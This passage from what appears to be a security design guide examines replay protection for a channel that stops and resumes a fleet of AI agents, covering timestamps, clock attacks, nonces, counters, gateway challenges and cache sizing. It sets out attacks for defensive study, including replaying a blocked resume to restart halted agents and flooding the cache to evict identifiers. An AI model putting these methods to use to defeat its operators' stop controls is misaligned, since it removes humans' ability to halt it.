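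RCAN has the opposite problem with stops. It tolerates clock drift of 5 seconds in either direction. If this means the difference between two clocks, drift leaves at least 5 seconds of the 10-second SAFETY window for delivery. If each clock may be off by 5 seconds, the difference can reach 10 seconds and leave no time for delivery. The fleet's clocks are accurate enough for its stops to just fit within the window. But SAFETY messages always use the shorter of their own window and the general one, which an operator may set as low as 5 seconds. Setting it that low to tighten routine commands would make the fleet refuse genuine stops.

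RCAN's freshness rule tests only whether a message is too old. A message timestamped an hour ahead has a negative age, so it passes, and only the separate rule on time synchronisation could catch it. An implementer should make the check itself reject timestamps too far in the past or the future.

### How clocks go wrong

The values of 10 and 4 seconds hold only while every clock stays within 2 seconds of true time. Most computers keep time with a quartz crystal, which runs slightly fast or slow, and correct it using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which gets the current time from time servers. NTP usually keeps a clock within tens of milliseconds of true time. If NTP stops working, a clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day and reaches the 2-second limit in roughly 28 hours. Nothing appears to break before then, so the fault can easily go unnoticed.

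A device may also start without knowing the time, since many small devices have no battery to keep a clock running while the power is off. If a gateway starts with its clock at 1970, every genuine command looks decades ahead and fails the check. Restoring a time saved to disk at shutdown can be worse. After 20 minutes without power, the gateway's clock is 20 minutes slow, so new commands look too far ahead, while a resume command recorded just before the power failed still looks fresh.

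SNMPv3 avoids this problem by not using the time of day. Each device stores a count of how often it has started and measures the seconds since the last start. The sender learns both numbers from the device and puts them in its messages, so a message recorded before a restart has the wrong count afterward. But if the device cannot read its stored count, Blumenthal and Wijnen require it to refuse all authenticated messages until somebody visits and reconfigures it. That may be acceptable for a printer, but a gateway with a damaged count file would refuse stop commands until then.

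A fast clock at the sender creates a less obvious risk, which the computer scientist Li Gong described in 1992. Suppose a dispatcher's laptop is an hour fast and signs a resume command at 14:02 with the timestamp 15:02. The gateways reject it because the timestamp is too far ahead. The dispatcher corrects the clock and signs another resume command. An attacker who kept a copy of the first command can still send it between 15:01:56 and 15:02:10 by the gateway's clock, when its timestamp falls inside the window. As with an intercepted command, the list of accepted identifiers doesn't catch it, because the gateways never accepted it the first time.

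A narrower window only shortens the period in which the attacker must act. A better defence is for the gateway to check the signature on any message timestamped in the future and, if it is genuine, store the message's identifier until the timestamp has expired. The gateway should also alert the staff, since one of the clocks must be wrong. Neither step works if an attacker has kept the message from reaching any gateway, so the safest response to a sender whose clock has run far ahead is to replace its signing key, which invalidates everything it signed with the old key.

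Attackers can also change clocks. Dark Reading's *Undermining Security By Attacking Computer Clocks* reports that Boston University researchers found several ways to do this through flaws in NTP that have since been patched. CIO's *Researchers warn computer clocks can be easily scrambled* describes a separate incident in which computers that set their clocks from US Navy time servers had trouble with phone systems, routers and authentication systems.

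False time on a control channel can make a gateway accept replayed commands and reject genuine ones. If an attacker sets the gateway's clock back by 36 hours and 40 minutes on Tuesday night, Monday's recorded resume looks new, and every genuine stop appears to come from a day and a half in the future. A smaller change is enough to block commands. With a 10-second window, moving the clock forward by 11 seconds makes every message from an accurate sender look too old. A 300-second window would force the attacker to move the clock by 5 minutes, but this is a weak argument for a wider window, because an attacker who can set the clock freely can move it 5 minutes as easily as 11 seconds.

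### The WireGuard lockout

Some receivers remember the latest timestamp from each sender and accept only newer ones, so they don't need a window. WireGuard, widely used software for encrypted network connections, does this with the first message of each connection. Jason Donenfeld, who wrote WireGuard, explained the danger of this method on a mailing list (Donenfeld (2021), *another thread on montonic counter alternatives*).

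An attacker can set the victim's clock to the highest value a timestamp can hold, for example by sending false NTP replies. When the victim next opens a connection, the other side records that value as the latest timestamp. No later timestamp is possible, so the other side refuses every further connection from the victim, even after somebody corrects the clock. If the other side restarts and loses the value, the attacker can restore it by replaying a recording of the victim's message. The victim can recover only by changing its key. Setting the clock back does less harm, because the victim can connect again as soon as its clock is right.

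The US government's vulnerability database describes the same outcome, a private key that "becomes permanently useless" (NVD's *CVE-2021-46873*, 2023). Debian's *CVE-2021-46873* classes the flaw as a generic protocol issue, so fixing one program's code would not remove it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-46873* (2023) rates its severity as medium and lists several releases, including 26.04 LTS, as vulnerable with the fix deferred. A February 2024 note on the Ubuntu page says that the WireGuard project did not appear to have a fix. None of these pages reports an actual attack. Varner (2021), replying to Donenfeld in the same thread, wrote that her own setup had been vulnerable and that she thought such setups were common, though she had no data.

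A gateway that accepts only messages newer than the last one could fail in the same way without an attacker. Suppose a fault sets the clock on a dispatcher's laptop to 2036 for a minute, and the laptop signs a routine pause during that minute. If the gateway accepts the pause and records its timestamp, it will refuse that dispatcher's stops until 2036.

The defence is to apply the limit $F$ first, so that the gateway never records a timestamp more than 4 seconds ahead of its own clock. Varner suggested a similar option for WireGuard, which would refuse timestamps more than 20 minutes off. Donenfeld had already considered such a limit but objected that it requires a correct clock at the receiver and could cause serious problems for devices that start without the time. This objection matters for small robots but much less for gateways, which are servers and can have battery-backed clocks. The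 limit fails if the same false time reaches both the laptop and the gateway, because the timestamp then looks correct. Senders and gateways should therefore not depend on a single time server.

### Protecting the time itself

For Kerberos, Neuman and colleagues require any protocol that sets clocks over the network to be secure against attackers. Most computers use NTP without authenticating the server's replies. Network Time Security (NTS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8915 in 2020, adds this authentication. The gateway first opens a TLS connection to the time provider, checks its certificate, and establishes shared keys. Every later reply has a tag that only a holder of those keys can make. The reply also repeats a random value from the request, so an attacker cannot replay an old reply.

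NTS cannot stop an attacker from delaying packets. NTP calculates the time as if the request and the reply took equally long, so an attacker who delays only the reply by $x$ seconds shifts the clock by $x/2$. A gateway that ignores any exchange longer than 1 second limits this error to half a second. The gateway's clock must also be roughly right before NTS starts, because a certificate is valid only between two dates. A battery-backed clock that is accurate to within a day is normally enough.

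Authentication shows which server a reply came from, but that server may have the wrong time. SecurityWeek's *NTP Servers Exposed to Long-Distance Wireless Attacks* reports that most time servers ultimately depend on atomic clocks, satellite signals or radio signals, and that researchers have shown an attacker with inexpensive equipment can change the time on NTP servers wirelessly from a long distance. A gateway with three time sources can reject a wrong one by comparing it with the other two, and a fourth source lets it do so even when one is out of service. This works only if the sources are independent, so three servers that take their time from the same antenna count as one source.

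A gateway can also limit how far a single correction can move its clock. It might accept corrections of up to half a second and ask a person to approve anything larger. Donenfeld points out that such a limit doesn't protect the first clock setting after start-up, since there is no earlier time to compare it with. An attacker can also stay within the limit by moving the clock half a second every hour, which adds up to 11 seconds in 22 hours.

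An alarm on clock offset covers this gap, and the control messages provide the data for it. Delivery can only add to a message's apparent age, so the lowest age among a sender's recent messages is close to the difference between the two clocks. If a dispatcher's lowest age is usually 0.1 seconds and falls to −1.4, the dispatcher's clock has moved ahead of the gateway's by about 1.5 seconds. If the ages for all senders shift together, the fault is probably in the gateway's own clock. With the alarm set at half a second, the staff would have about 21 hours to repair a clock that gains 1.7 seconds a day before its offset reaches the 2-second limit. If the gateway can no longer trust its own clock, it should use the defaults for doubtful commands, obeying stops and refusing resumes.

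The gateway can help a sender with a bad clock by including its own time in a signed refusal. SNMPv3 devices do this, and the sender uses the device's time in its next message. If a dispatcher's laptop is 15 seconds slow, its software can then sign the stop again with the corrected time and resend it immediately, so the dispatcher doesn't have to diagnose the problem during an emergency. The software should use the correction only in messages to that gateway and should not change the laptop's clock. Neuman and colleagues have a similar rule, because otherwise a user who colludes with an attacker could reset a workstation's clock with a faked reply.

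This automatic correction suits stops better than resumes. If an attacker has pushed the gateway's clock forward, a sender that adopts the gateway's time will sign commands with future timestamps, and the attacker can save copies to replay when those times arrive. A stop replayed an hour later is mostly a nuisance, but a replayed resume could restart agents that somebody has halted in the meantime. The software should ask a person to check the time before it signs a resume again.

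## Nonces, counters and challenges

Timestamp windows work only while the sender's and gateway's clocks roughly agree. Three other methods let the gateway recognise a new message without comparing clocks. The sender can put a random nonce in each message or number its messages with a counter, or the gateway can issue a challenge, a value that it chooses and expects back inside the signed command. All three methods catch copies, but only the challenge proves that a command is recent.

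### A random nonce from the sender

1. The dispatcher's software generates a random number, adds it to the command and signs the two together.
2. The gateway checks the signature and looks for the number in its record of accepted nonces.
3. If the number is there, the gateway treats the message as a copy. If not, it obeys the command and adds the number to the record.

The signature has to cover the nonce, because otherwise an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old command. The nonce also has to be long enough that new commands are unlikely to repeat an old one. A 32-bit nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values, and after one day the gateways have recorded 4.32 million of them. A new stop command would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an old nonce and looking like a replay. With 128 bits, the chance is too small to matter.

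With this method, senders don't have to keep any state or coordinate with each other, and their messages can arrive in any order. But the gateway must store each nonce for as long as it would still accept the message. If it checks nothing else, it must keep the nonce for as long as it trusts the key. Designs such as aiAuthZ therefore add an acceptance window, so that the gateway can delete a nonce once its timestamp has expired.

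### A counter with a sliding window

A counter replaces this long record with a few bytes. Each sender numbers its messages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the signature covers the number. If the connection delivers everything in order, the gateway can store the last number and accept only the next one. *RFC 8613* (Selander, 2019) allows this for OSCORE, a protocol that encrypts messages to small devices such as sensors and locks, but warns that it may be too strict where messages can get lost.

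IPsec, which encrypts traffic between computers or whole networks, has to cope with lost and reordered packets. Kent (2005), in *RFC 4303*, specifies a sliding window for it. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and keeps a record of which numbers just below it have already arrived. A window of 64 with a highest number of 1,000 covers 937 to 1,000. If number 990 is still missing, the receiver handles the next four arrivals like this:

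| Arrival | Window at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 937 to 1,000 | Above the window, so accepted; the window moves to 938 to 1,001 |
| 990 | 938 to 1,001 | Inside the window and not yet recorded, so accepted and recorded |
| 990 | 938 to 1,001 | Already recorded, so refused as a copy |
| 930 | 938 to 1,001 | Below the window, so refused |

The receiver refuses 930 because it no longer has a record of whether that number arrived before. The message could be a replay or a genuine stop that took a slow route. Kent requires receivers to support a window of at least 32, prefers 64 as the default and recommends a larger one for faster links.

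A window of 64 could be too small for the fleet. If a supervising program sends 20 commands a second and one takes the full 6 seconds to arrive, up to 120 later commands can overtake it, so the window must be at least 121. A window of 128 needs only 16 bytes of memory, so there is no reason to use a smaller one. Giving stops their own counter is safer, because routine traffic then can't push a stop out of the window.

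The gateway must move the window only for messages with a valid signature. It must also check and record each message's number in one indivisible step, as Selander requires, or two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass.

An operator should give every dispatcher and every supervising program its own key and counter. If two dispatchers shared a key and each counted from 1, the gateway would reject many of their messages as copies. IPsec cannot coordinate several senders on one connection, so Kent recommends turning off the sequence number check in that case.

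Counters also have to survive restarts at both ends. If a dispatcher's laptop loses its count and starts again from 1, the gateway refuses everything the laptop signs, including stop commands, until the count catches up. If the gateway loses its window and starts from zero, it accepts old recorded messages as new. Restoring either machine from a backup causes the same problem because it sets the count back.

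A sender can avoid writing to disk for every message by reserving numbers in blocks. For example, it writes 2,000 to disk, uses the numbers below that, and writes 3,000 before going further. After a crash, it continues from the number on disk and skips any unused numbers below it. This jump may move the receiver's window past messages still in transit, so the sender should repeat any unacknowledged stop under a new number.

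The two ends can also agree on a new key after each restart. Both counters then start again from zero, and old recordings fail the check because they were made with the old key. Keys installed by hand do not change at a restart, so the count has to stay correct until somebody replaces the key. Kent advises against offering replay protection on connections that use such keys.

### A message can be new to the gateway and still be old

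Neither a sender's nonce nor a counter catches a command that an attacker intercepted before it reached the gateway.

*More Lightweight, yet Stronger* (Krentz and Voigt, 2024) distinguishes "sequential freshness" from "strong freshness". Sequential freshness means that a receiver accepts no message more than once. Strong freshness means that it can also tell whether a message was sent within a limited time before it arrived. In the paper's example, a counter protects a door lock. An attacker delays the owner's command to open the door until the owner is out of sight, and the lock then accepts it. The attack may work even if the lock has received other commands in the meantime, because the sliding window accepts some late messages.

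Newer car keys have the same weakness. They use a rolling code, which changes with every press of the button, but security researchers have shown that a code the car never received can stay valid and be used to unlock it later.

With a sliding window, a blocked message expires only when enough later messages have arrived. If the window holds $N$ numbers and the sender's later messages arrive at a rate $r$, the blocked message stays acceptable for about

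$$\frac{N}{r}.$$

A window of 64 moves past a blocked message in 3.2 seconds when a supervising program sends 20 messages a second, but takes 6.4 days when a dispatcher sends ten commands a day. A counter therefore protects frequent automatic traffic fairly well and gives the least protection to rare commands from people, which include most resume commands.

Selander acknowledges that, for requests, OSCORE guarantees only that the message is "not older than the security context", meaning the set of keys and counters that the two ends share. If the two ends have used the same keys for a month, the command may be a month old. Selander adds that devices that control machinery need a stronger guarantee.

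Requiring each resume to name the stop it lifts does not close the gap either. Suppose a dispatcher stops the fleet at 14:00 over a data leak, believes the leak is fixed at 14:20 and signs a resume. An attacker blocks the resume and keeps a copy. Before trying again, the dispatcher learns that the leak has a second cause and decides to leave the agents stopped overnight. At 23:00 the attacker delivers the resume. Its nonce is new, its number is inside the window, and the stop it names is still in force, so 2,000 agents restart while the leak is still open. A timestamp window would reject this resume if the clocks were right, and a challenge would reject it even if the dispatcher's clock were wrong.

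### A challenge from the gateway

With a challenge, a resume takes four steps:

1. The dispatcher's software asks the gateway to resume the agents.
2. The gateway leaves them stopped and replies with an unpredictable value, noting when it made it.
3. The software puts this value into the resume, signs the whole command and sends it.
4. The gateway checks the signature, confirms that it issued the value less than $T$ seconds ago and that no resume has used it, and then obeys.

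A signed command that includes the gateway's challenge value cannot be older than the challenge, because nobody could have signed the value before the gateway created it. This fails if an attacker can guess the value in advance, so the value cannot be a simple count.

*RFC 9175* (Amsüss, Preuß Mattsson and Selander) defines such a challenge, called the Echo option, for CoAP, the small-device protocol that OSCORE builds on. In its example, a client sends a lock a request to open. The lock rejects the request and returns a challenge that it generated at second 9 on its own clock. The client repeats the request with the challenge included. This request arrives at second 10, so the lock calculates that the challenge is 1 second old, which is below the limit, and opens.

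The gateway only has to measure the time since it made the challenge. Amsüss and colleagues recommend a clock that nobody can set back, and they allow a simple timer that starts from zero at each reboot, as long as the server rejects every challenge from before the reboot. Feeding the gateway false network time therefore doesn't help an attacker.

The fleet's network gives the value of $T$. The challenge may take 6 seconds to reach the dispatcher and the resume another 6 to come back. If the dispatcher has already confirmed the decision and the software signs within a second,

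$$T = 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 \text{ seconds}.$$

An attacker can delay a resume command for less than 13 seconds, close to the 14 seconds that the timestamp window allows, but the limit no longer depends on two clocks agreeing.

Krentz and Voigt consider challenges weak because, with CoAP's default settings, each one must stay valid for at least 51 seconds. Their design measures the difference between the two clocks, builds timestamps into the encryption and rejects messages delayed by more than 7.848 seconds. But 45 of the 51 seconds allow the sender to keep retransmitting the same request, and a sender that asks for a new challenge before each retry does not need them.

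The gateway can store each challenge or build challenges that need no storage. Amsüss and colleagues estimate that storing a random value and its time takes 13 bytes, and they warn that an attacker can exhaust the memory by requesting challenges in bulk. The danger is small for a gateway, since 20,000 requests a second for 13 seconds would fill less than 3.4 megabytes, but a small robot might not have that much to spare. The robot can instead send a timestamp with a MAC made from a key that only it holds. The MAC lets the robot recognise its own timestamp when the challenge comes back, but does not limit a challenge to one use, so the robot must still store the identifiers of accepted commands until their challenges expire.

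A challenge can also expire because of an event. In another example from Amsüss and colleagues, the challenge is the number of times the lock has operated, so any use of the lock invalidates it. That number is easy to guess, and they permit such values only where the server can trust the client. A gateway can get the same effect safely by changing its secret key whenever a stop arrives, which cancels every earlier challenge. A resume signed two seconds before a new stop would then fail, even though it is within the 13-second limit. The time limit is still necessary because in the data leak case no new stop arrived between 14:20 and 23:00.

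### Commands signed in advance

Challenges also protect against people who have temporary access to a signing key. The IETF's *RFC 9449* defines DPoP, a way for a program calling an online service to prove that it holds a particular key. The RFC describes a bank employee who uses a bank computer to sign requests with future timestamps and copies them to another machine for later use. Someone with ten minutes at a dispatcher's unlocked console could similarly sign a resume command for every hour of the next month. Each command would have a new nonce and, if sent at the right hour, a correct timestamp. If the gateway requires a challenge, the intruder cannot prepare these commands in advance because the challenge values do not exist yet.

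DPoP lets a server supply such a value, which the specification calls a nonce. Once a server has given a client a nonce, it must refuse any later proof without one. A gateway needs the same rule for resume commands. If it accepted these commands without a challenge and checked only their timestamps, the intruder's collection would still work.

A DPoP signature covers the address and method of a request but not the body. The proof would therefore show that the console recently sent something to the override endpoint, but not whether it was "resume agent 12" or "resume all agents". The specification relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body, and that connection often ends at a load balancer. The specification also permits additional signed fields, so an operator can add a hash of the full command.

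### Needham–Schroeder and its repair

Protocol designers learned the value of a challenge from an early mistake. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which a trusted server helps two computers, usually called Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key. Alice sends the server a nonce, and the server returns it with the new key and a copy of the key encrypted for Bob, so Alice knows the reply is new. She forwards the encrypted copy to Bob, who contributed nothing to it and so cannot tell when the server made it.

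Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco described the resulting attack in 1981. An attacker who has obtained an old key resends Bob the sealed copy of it. Bob responds with his own nonce, encrypted with that key, so the attacker can read it and answer correctly. Bob's test proves that the other side knows the key, but not that the key is new.

Kerberos fixed the flaw with timestamps, which made it depend on synchronised clocks. In Needham and Schroeder's own fix, published in 1987, Bob supplies a nonce before the server seals the key. The Neuman–Stubblebine protocol of 1993 combines the two ideas. Bob supplies a timestamp from his own clock, the server seals it in with the key, and Bob later checks it against the same clock, which doesn't need to agree with anyone else's. Researchers later found attacks on the protocol as a whole, but receivers still use their own timestamps as challenges in the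 Echo option and in DPoP, where a server may put its own time into the nonce.

### What the extra round trip costs

A challenge slows a command because the request, the challenge and the signed command can each take up to 6 seconds to arrive. A resume that would have arrived within 6 seconds may now take 18. This delay hardly matters for a resume, since the agents are safe while they wait, but a delayed stop would leave them running for up to 12 seconds longer. If each of the 2,000 agents acts once every 5 seconds, that is up to 4,800 more actions.

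It also requires the path from the gateway back to the dispatcher to work. A broken route or a badly configured firewall can block replies while commands still get through. A stop that depended on a challenge would then fail, although the gateway was receiving every message the dispatcher sent. Flooding makes this worse. In a flood that lets 5% of messages through, the request and the signed command both have to survive, and the chance of that is

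$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%.$$

Both the Echo option and DPoP allow a server to include the next challenge in its reply to a successful request. This can avoid most of the extra round trips, but the first request still needs one. In January 2026 a developer complained to the OAuth working group, which is responsible for DPoP, that programs have to obtain their first nonce through an error message. Will (2026) was among those who replied, in *Question*.

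Challenges issued in advance are weaker because they have to stay valid for longer. According to http.dev's *DPoP-Nonce*, the login provider Okta changes its nonce daily and accepts old ones for three days, while the protocol behind the social network Bluesky requires a change within five minutes. Both comply with the specification, which sets no limit on how long a nonce stays valid. With Okta's setting, an attacker could block a resume command on Monday and still get it accepted on Tuesday night. That may be acceptable for reading a calendar, but a control channel needs a limit in seconds.

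Each of the fleet's three gateways accepts only challenges it issued. To resume all 2,000 agents, the dispatcher's software has to collect three challenges and sign either three commands or one command containing all three challenges. If one gateway doesn't answer, its agents stay stopped until it does. If the gateways shared a secret key, one challenge would work for all three, but an intruder on one gateway could then make challenges for the others, and an attacker could use the same resume command once at each gateway.

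### Monitoring numbers in industrial safety

Industrial safety systems can use a related method that runs continuously. The OPC Foundation specifies OPC UA Safety, which carries safety signals between machines over ordinary networks and follows the principles of IEC 61784-3, an international standard for such links. The device that acts on the signal, such as a motor controller, regularly sends a request with a MonitoringNumber and starts a timer. The device that supplies the signal, such as an emergency-stop button, replies with its current state and the same number.

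The motor controller checks that the number matches, to detect a reply that is out of order, and uses a timer to detect one that is too late. Only the motor controller needs a timer, so the two devices don't have to synchronise their clocks. The OPC Foundation rates the method as sufficient for applications up to the highest of the four safety integrity levels used in industry.

If a reply fails a check, the controller discards it and may ask again. If errors become too frequent, the controller stops using the received values and switches to "fail-safe substitute values", which are zeros. If the designer makes zero mean "stop", cutting the cable halts the motor. The motor then runs only while acceptable replies keep arriving, so an attacker who blocks messages can cause a false stop but cannot prevent a genuine one.

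These protections guard against faults, not attackers. The specification explicitly excludes security and assumes that the underlying network provides enough. The checksum it specifies for detecting altered data uses no secret key, so anyone who can write to the network can calculate a valid one.

An operator can use the pattern for supervising programs' heartbeats, with random values instead of sequential numbers and signatures instead of checksums. Each gateway sends the supervising program a new value every second, and the program signs it and sends it back. An attacker can't reuse a recorded heartbeat, because it contains the wrong value. Three gateways need three exchanges a second. If each of the 2,000 agents sent its own request every 5 seconds, there would be 400 exchanges a second, many times the fleet's normal traffic.

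### Choosing a method for each command

A resume command should always require a challenge. Resume commands are rare and can wait 18 seconds, and wrongly accepting one can restart agents that somebody stopped for good reason. The same applies to approvals and to commands that raise a limit.

A stop should need only one message in one direction, so a sender's nonce and a timestamp suit it best. The console can include the latest challenge if it has one, so that the gateway can confirm the stop is recent even when their clocks differ, but the gateway must never require a challenge.

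If each configuration change carries a version number that only increases, that number already serves as a counter. It is tied to the settings rather than the sender, and it needs no sliding window because an older version should never replace a newer one. The counter does not catch an update that an attacker holds back and delivers before anything newer is installed, so changes that give agents more freedom also need a challenge.

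| Command | Sender's nonce | Counter | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Use, with a timestamp; it identifies copies | Optional; keep it separate from routine traffic | Never require |
| Resume | Useful for catching copies, but not enough | Not enough; a blocked resume may pass days later | Require, with a limit of 13 seconds and cancellation by any new stop |
| Configuration | Useful for catching copies | Use, as a version number that only increases | Require for changes that loosen a restriction |

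## How long to remember processed identifiers and how much memory it takes

The gateway can use a nonce to detect a copied message only while the original's nonce is in the processed-identifier cache, its record of the identifiers it has accepted. The fleet of 2,000 agents sends about 1.6 billion messages a year, so storing a year of 40-byte identifiers would take 63 gigabytes. Deleting identifiers once their timestamps expire avoids storing that much, and a participant in a 2003 discussion at OASIS, a standards body, gave the same reason for combining nonces with timestamps in web services. But several published designs seem to delete identifiers a little too early.

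### Deriving the lifetime of an entry

With a window of $W = 10$ seconds for old messages and $F = 4$ seconds for messages ahead of the gateway's clock, a message with timestamp $T$ passes while the gateway's clock reads between $T - F$ and $T + W$. If the original arrives at the earliest of these moments, a copy can pass the timestamp check until the latest. The entry must therefore last

$$L = (T + W) - (T - F) = W + F = 14 \text{ seconds}.$$

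Keeping entries only for $W$, the maximum age of a message, is an easy mistake that can let a replayed command through. Suppose $W$ is 10 seconds and a supervising program with a fast clock signs "raise the limit by 10" with the timestamp 14:30:04. The command reaches a gateway whose slow clock reads 14:30:00. The gateway deletes the entry at 14:30:10, but the timestamp stays valid until 14:30:14, so for 4 seconds a recorded copy passes both checks and raises the limit again.

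The length of the gap is how far the timestamp was ahead of the gateway's clock. On test machines with accurate clocks there is no gap, so ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake.

The gateway can store the time $T + W$ with each identifier and delete the entry when its clock passes that time, instead of counting 14 seconds from arrival. Most messages arrive with an age close to zero, so their entries last about 10 seconds. This method also works for the rejected resume message from a laptop whose clock is an hour fast. The gateway has to keep that identifier for an hour and 10 seconds, and a fixed 14-second lifetime would delete it too early.

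Some messages include their own expiry time. Shibboleth's *OPProfileConfiguration DPoPValidation*, a manual page for login software, describes a cache that keeps each record until that time. A gateway that does the same should refuse messages with an expiry time far in the future, or a faulty sender could fill the cache with entries that last for years.

When a sender signs a stop again to retry it, the retry has a new timestamp but keeps the old identifier. The gateway should extend the identifier's entry to match the newer timestamp. Otherwise an attacker could replay the retry after the original entry expires. An exact copy doesn't need this extension, and solid-pod-rs, a software library with a replay cache, correctly leaves the entry unchanged when a copy arrives.

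Keeping entries for an extra second also helps, because messages that have just expired become acceptable again if a time correction sets the gateway's clock back by half a second. Attesto's *Changelog* (2026), for a library that checks DPoP proofs, records a flaw in which two copies of a proof could both pass if they arrived together just as the entry expired, because the library looked up the expired entry and replaced it in two separate steps. Its developers made the replacement indivisible, but the flaw would also have been harmless if the proof's timestamp had expired before the entry did.

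### Published lifetimes

The same calculation can test other designs. OID4Pay's *DPoP nonces + per-jkt jti replay tables* describes a server that issues access tokens to agents and checks each request for replay. The table compares this design with Attesto, INK and RCAN.

| Design | Messages it accepts | Lifetime needed | Lifetime specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| INK | Up to 5 minutes old or 30 s ahead | 330 s | 600 s |
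| Attesto | Up to 60 s old by default, and 60 s ahead since June 2026 | 120 s | The whole window plus 1 s |
| RCAN 1.5 | Up to 30 s old, with 5 s of clock drift | 35 s | 30 s |
| OID4Pay | Up to 60 s old or 60 s ahead | 120 s | 60 s |

INK passes with 270 seconds to spare. Nonces need to be kept for longer than 5 minutes because of the 30-second allowance for fast clocks, but INK gives a different, doubtful reason, that an attacker could reuse a deleted nonce "with a fresh timestamp". An attacker without the key cannot change the timestamp if the signature covers it. If the signature doesn't cover it, the attacker can keep changing it forever, and a 10-minute cache only delays the attack.

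RCAN requires robots to delete entries that "age out of the window" but doesn't specify whether the age counts from the timestamp or from arrival. Counting from the timestamp leaves no gap in replay protection, but counting from arrival leaves one of up to 5 seconds if the sender's clock is 5 seconds ahead of the robot's. The usage example for RCAN's Python library passes both the identifier and the timestamp to the cache, so the library has the information it needs to count from the timestamp. An operator can test a robot by sending a command with a timestamp 4 seconds ahead of the robot's clock and resending the same command 32 seconds later. The robot should refuse the second copy.

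Counting from arrival would be much worse for a message dated an hour ahead, which RCAN's freshness rule does not exclude. An attacker could replay it every 30 seconds for an hour, about 120 times. Resumes are better protected under the default settings. Their window is at most 10 seconds, so with the same allowance for drift, the cache needs to keep their identifiers for only 15 seconds, and RCAN's cache keeps them for 30.

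OID4Pay leaves a gap of up to 60 seconds for a client whose clock is fast. The cause may be a common guideline for web services, repeated in Jade's *User Names and Passwords*, to keep nonces for at least as long as the timestamp limit. The guideline does not mention an allowance for timestamps in the future. A designer who keeps nonces only for that minimum time but also allows future timestamps creates this gap.

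Attesto's developers avoided this on 1 June 2026 by extending the lifetime of cache entries in the same release that began accepting proofs dated up to 60 seconds ahead. But the documentation for the later version 1.2.1 still described a lifetime equal to the maximum age alone, which could mislead anyone writing a replacement cache. In version 2.28.0, the cache has no lifetime setting of its own. The code that checks the timestamp calculates the lifetime and passes it to the cache with each identifier. A gateway should work the same way, so that nobody can widen the window and forget to extend the lifetime.

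### The OpenShell nonce cache

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In March 2026 NVIDIA added a nonce cache to the connection through which people open a command line inside a sandbox. Because a person could use this connection to kill an agent's process, it can serve as a control channel. OpenShell's *Sandbox Connect Architecture* describes how it works:

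1. OpenShell's gateway sends the sandbox one line of text, which contains a session token, a timestamp, a nonce and a MAC that covers all three.
2. The sandbox refuses the line if the timestamp differs from its own clock by more than 300 seconds in either direction, the default limit.
3. It recomputes the MAC and checks that it matches.
4. It looks for the nonce in its cache and refuses the line if the nonce is there.
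5. Otherwise it stores the nonce and opens the connection.

The sandbox then lets any user log in with any key or none, because it relies on the gateway to check them first. An attacker who can reach the sandbox and successfully replay the line can run commands there, so the nonce cache is an important defence.

The formula requires entries to last 600 seconds. The architecture document describes a cache of nonces seen "within the handshake skew window", which could mean 300 seconds or the full 600. If it means 300, a line from a gateway with a fast clock could be accepted twice. The risk is probably small, because the window for replay would be only as long as the difference between the two clocks, and machines in one data centre usually agree to within a fraction of a second. Some entries may also last longer than specified, because a background task removes expired ones only once a minute.

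The size of the window is uncertain, because an issue report for OpenShell gives it as 10 seconds, not 300. If the window is 10 seconds in either direction, entries would need to last 20 seconds. An operator should check the setting in the installed version before relying on either number.

### Sizing the cache

The number of entries is the rate of accepted messages multiplied by the lifetime. If one gateway receives all the fleet's messages, this is

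$$50 \times 14 = 700 \text{ entries}.$$

ai-memory, a software package with a similar cache, estimates 40 bytes per entry: 32 for a hash of the message's identifying fields and 8 for overhead. The fleet's cache would then take 28 kilobytes. MIT's *Replay cache file format* shows that Kerberos uses only 16 bytes per record, of which 12 identify the message and 4 give a time.

These estimates depend on entries having a fixed size. The Tor Project's cache also stores a fixed-length hash instead of the message. A gateway that stored identifiers as senders wrote them would need to limit their length, since one could otherwise take up a megabyte.

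Expired entries also occupy memory until the gateway removes them. If it removes them every 30 seconds, as Attesto does by default, an entry can remain for 44 seconds and the cache can reach 2,200 entries. The gateway should ignore expired entries when it checks for copies.

Now suppose an attacker steals a supervising program's key and signs 5,000 new messages a second. They all have valid signatures and new identifiers, so the gateway accepts them and the cache grows to

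$$5{,}000 \times 14 = 70{,}000 \text{ entries},$$

or 2.8 megabytes. This is trivial for a server. The attacker also can't add entries faster than the gateway can check signatures, provided that it stores an identifier only after checking the signature. The gateways in the first section can check 1,000 messages a second between them, so at most 14,000 accepted messages would need entries at any moment. An operator who sets the capacity to the maximum checking rate multiplied by the lifetime, with some room for expired entries, has a cache that this attack cannot fill.

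Default capacities may be much smaller. RCAN's 10,000 entries last 30 seconds, so the cache is full at

$$\frac{10{,}000}{30} \approx 333 \text{ messages a second}.$$

That is ample for one robot in normal use, but an attacker with the stolen key would fill it in 2 seconds. The defaults in *DpopConfig*, the settings of another library for checking DPoP proofs, leave less room. The library accepts proofs up to 300 seconds old or dated up to 30 seconds ahead, and its cache holds 8,192 nonces, enough for only 25 messages a second. The fleet's ordinary traffic alone would fill it in less than 3 minutes.

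Identifiers of messages rejected for having future timestamps need a separate store with a size limit. Otherwise, someone with a stolen key could sign thousands of messages dated next year, and the gateway would have to keep every identifier until then. After a few dozen such messages from one sender, replacing the key is safer than storing more identifiers.

### When the cache is full

A full cache can drop its oldest entries, as ai-memory's does. This keeps the channel working but makes replays possible again. Suppose the attacker's stolen key can only send heartbeats, but the attacker also has a recording of a dispatcher's command to "raise the limit by 10". If the cache holds 10,000 entries, the attacker can push out the command's identifier by sending 5,000 heartbeats a second for 2 seconds. The attacker can then replay the command and raise the limit, which the stolen key alone doesn't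 allow, and can repeat the whole process several times before the command's timestamp expires.

A gateway can instead refuse new messages until old entries expire. This prevents replays, but the flood can then block genuine commands. With 10,000 places and a 14-second lifetime, about 714 places become free each second for 5,050 incoming messages. The gateway therefore refuses about six in seven genuine messages, which might include a stop command.

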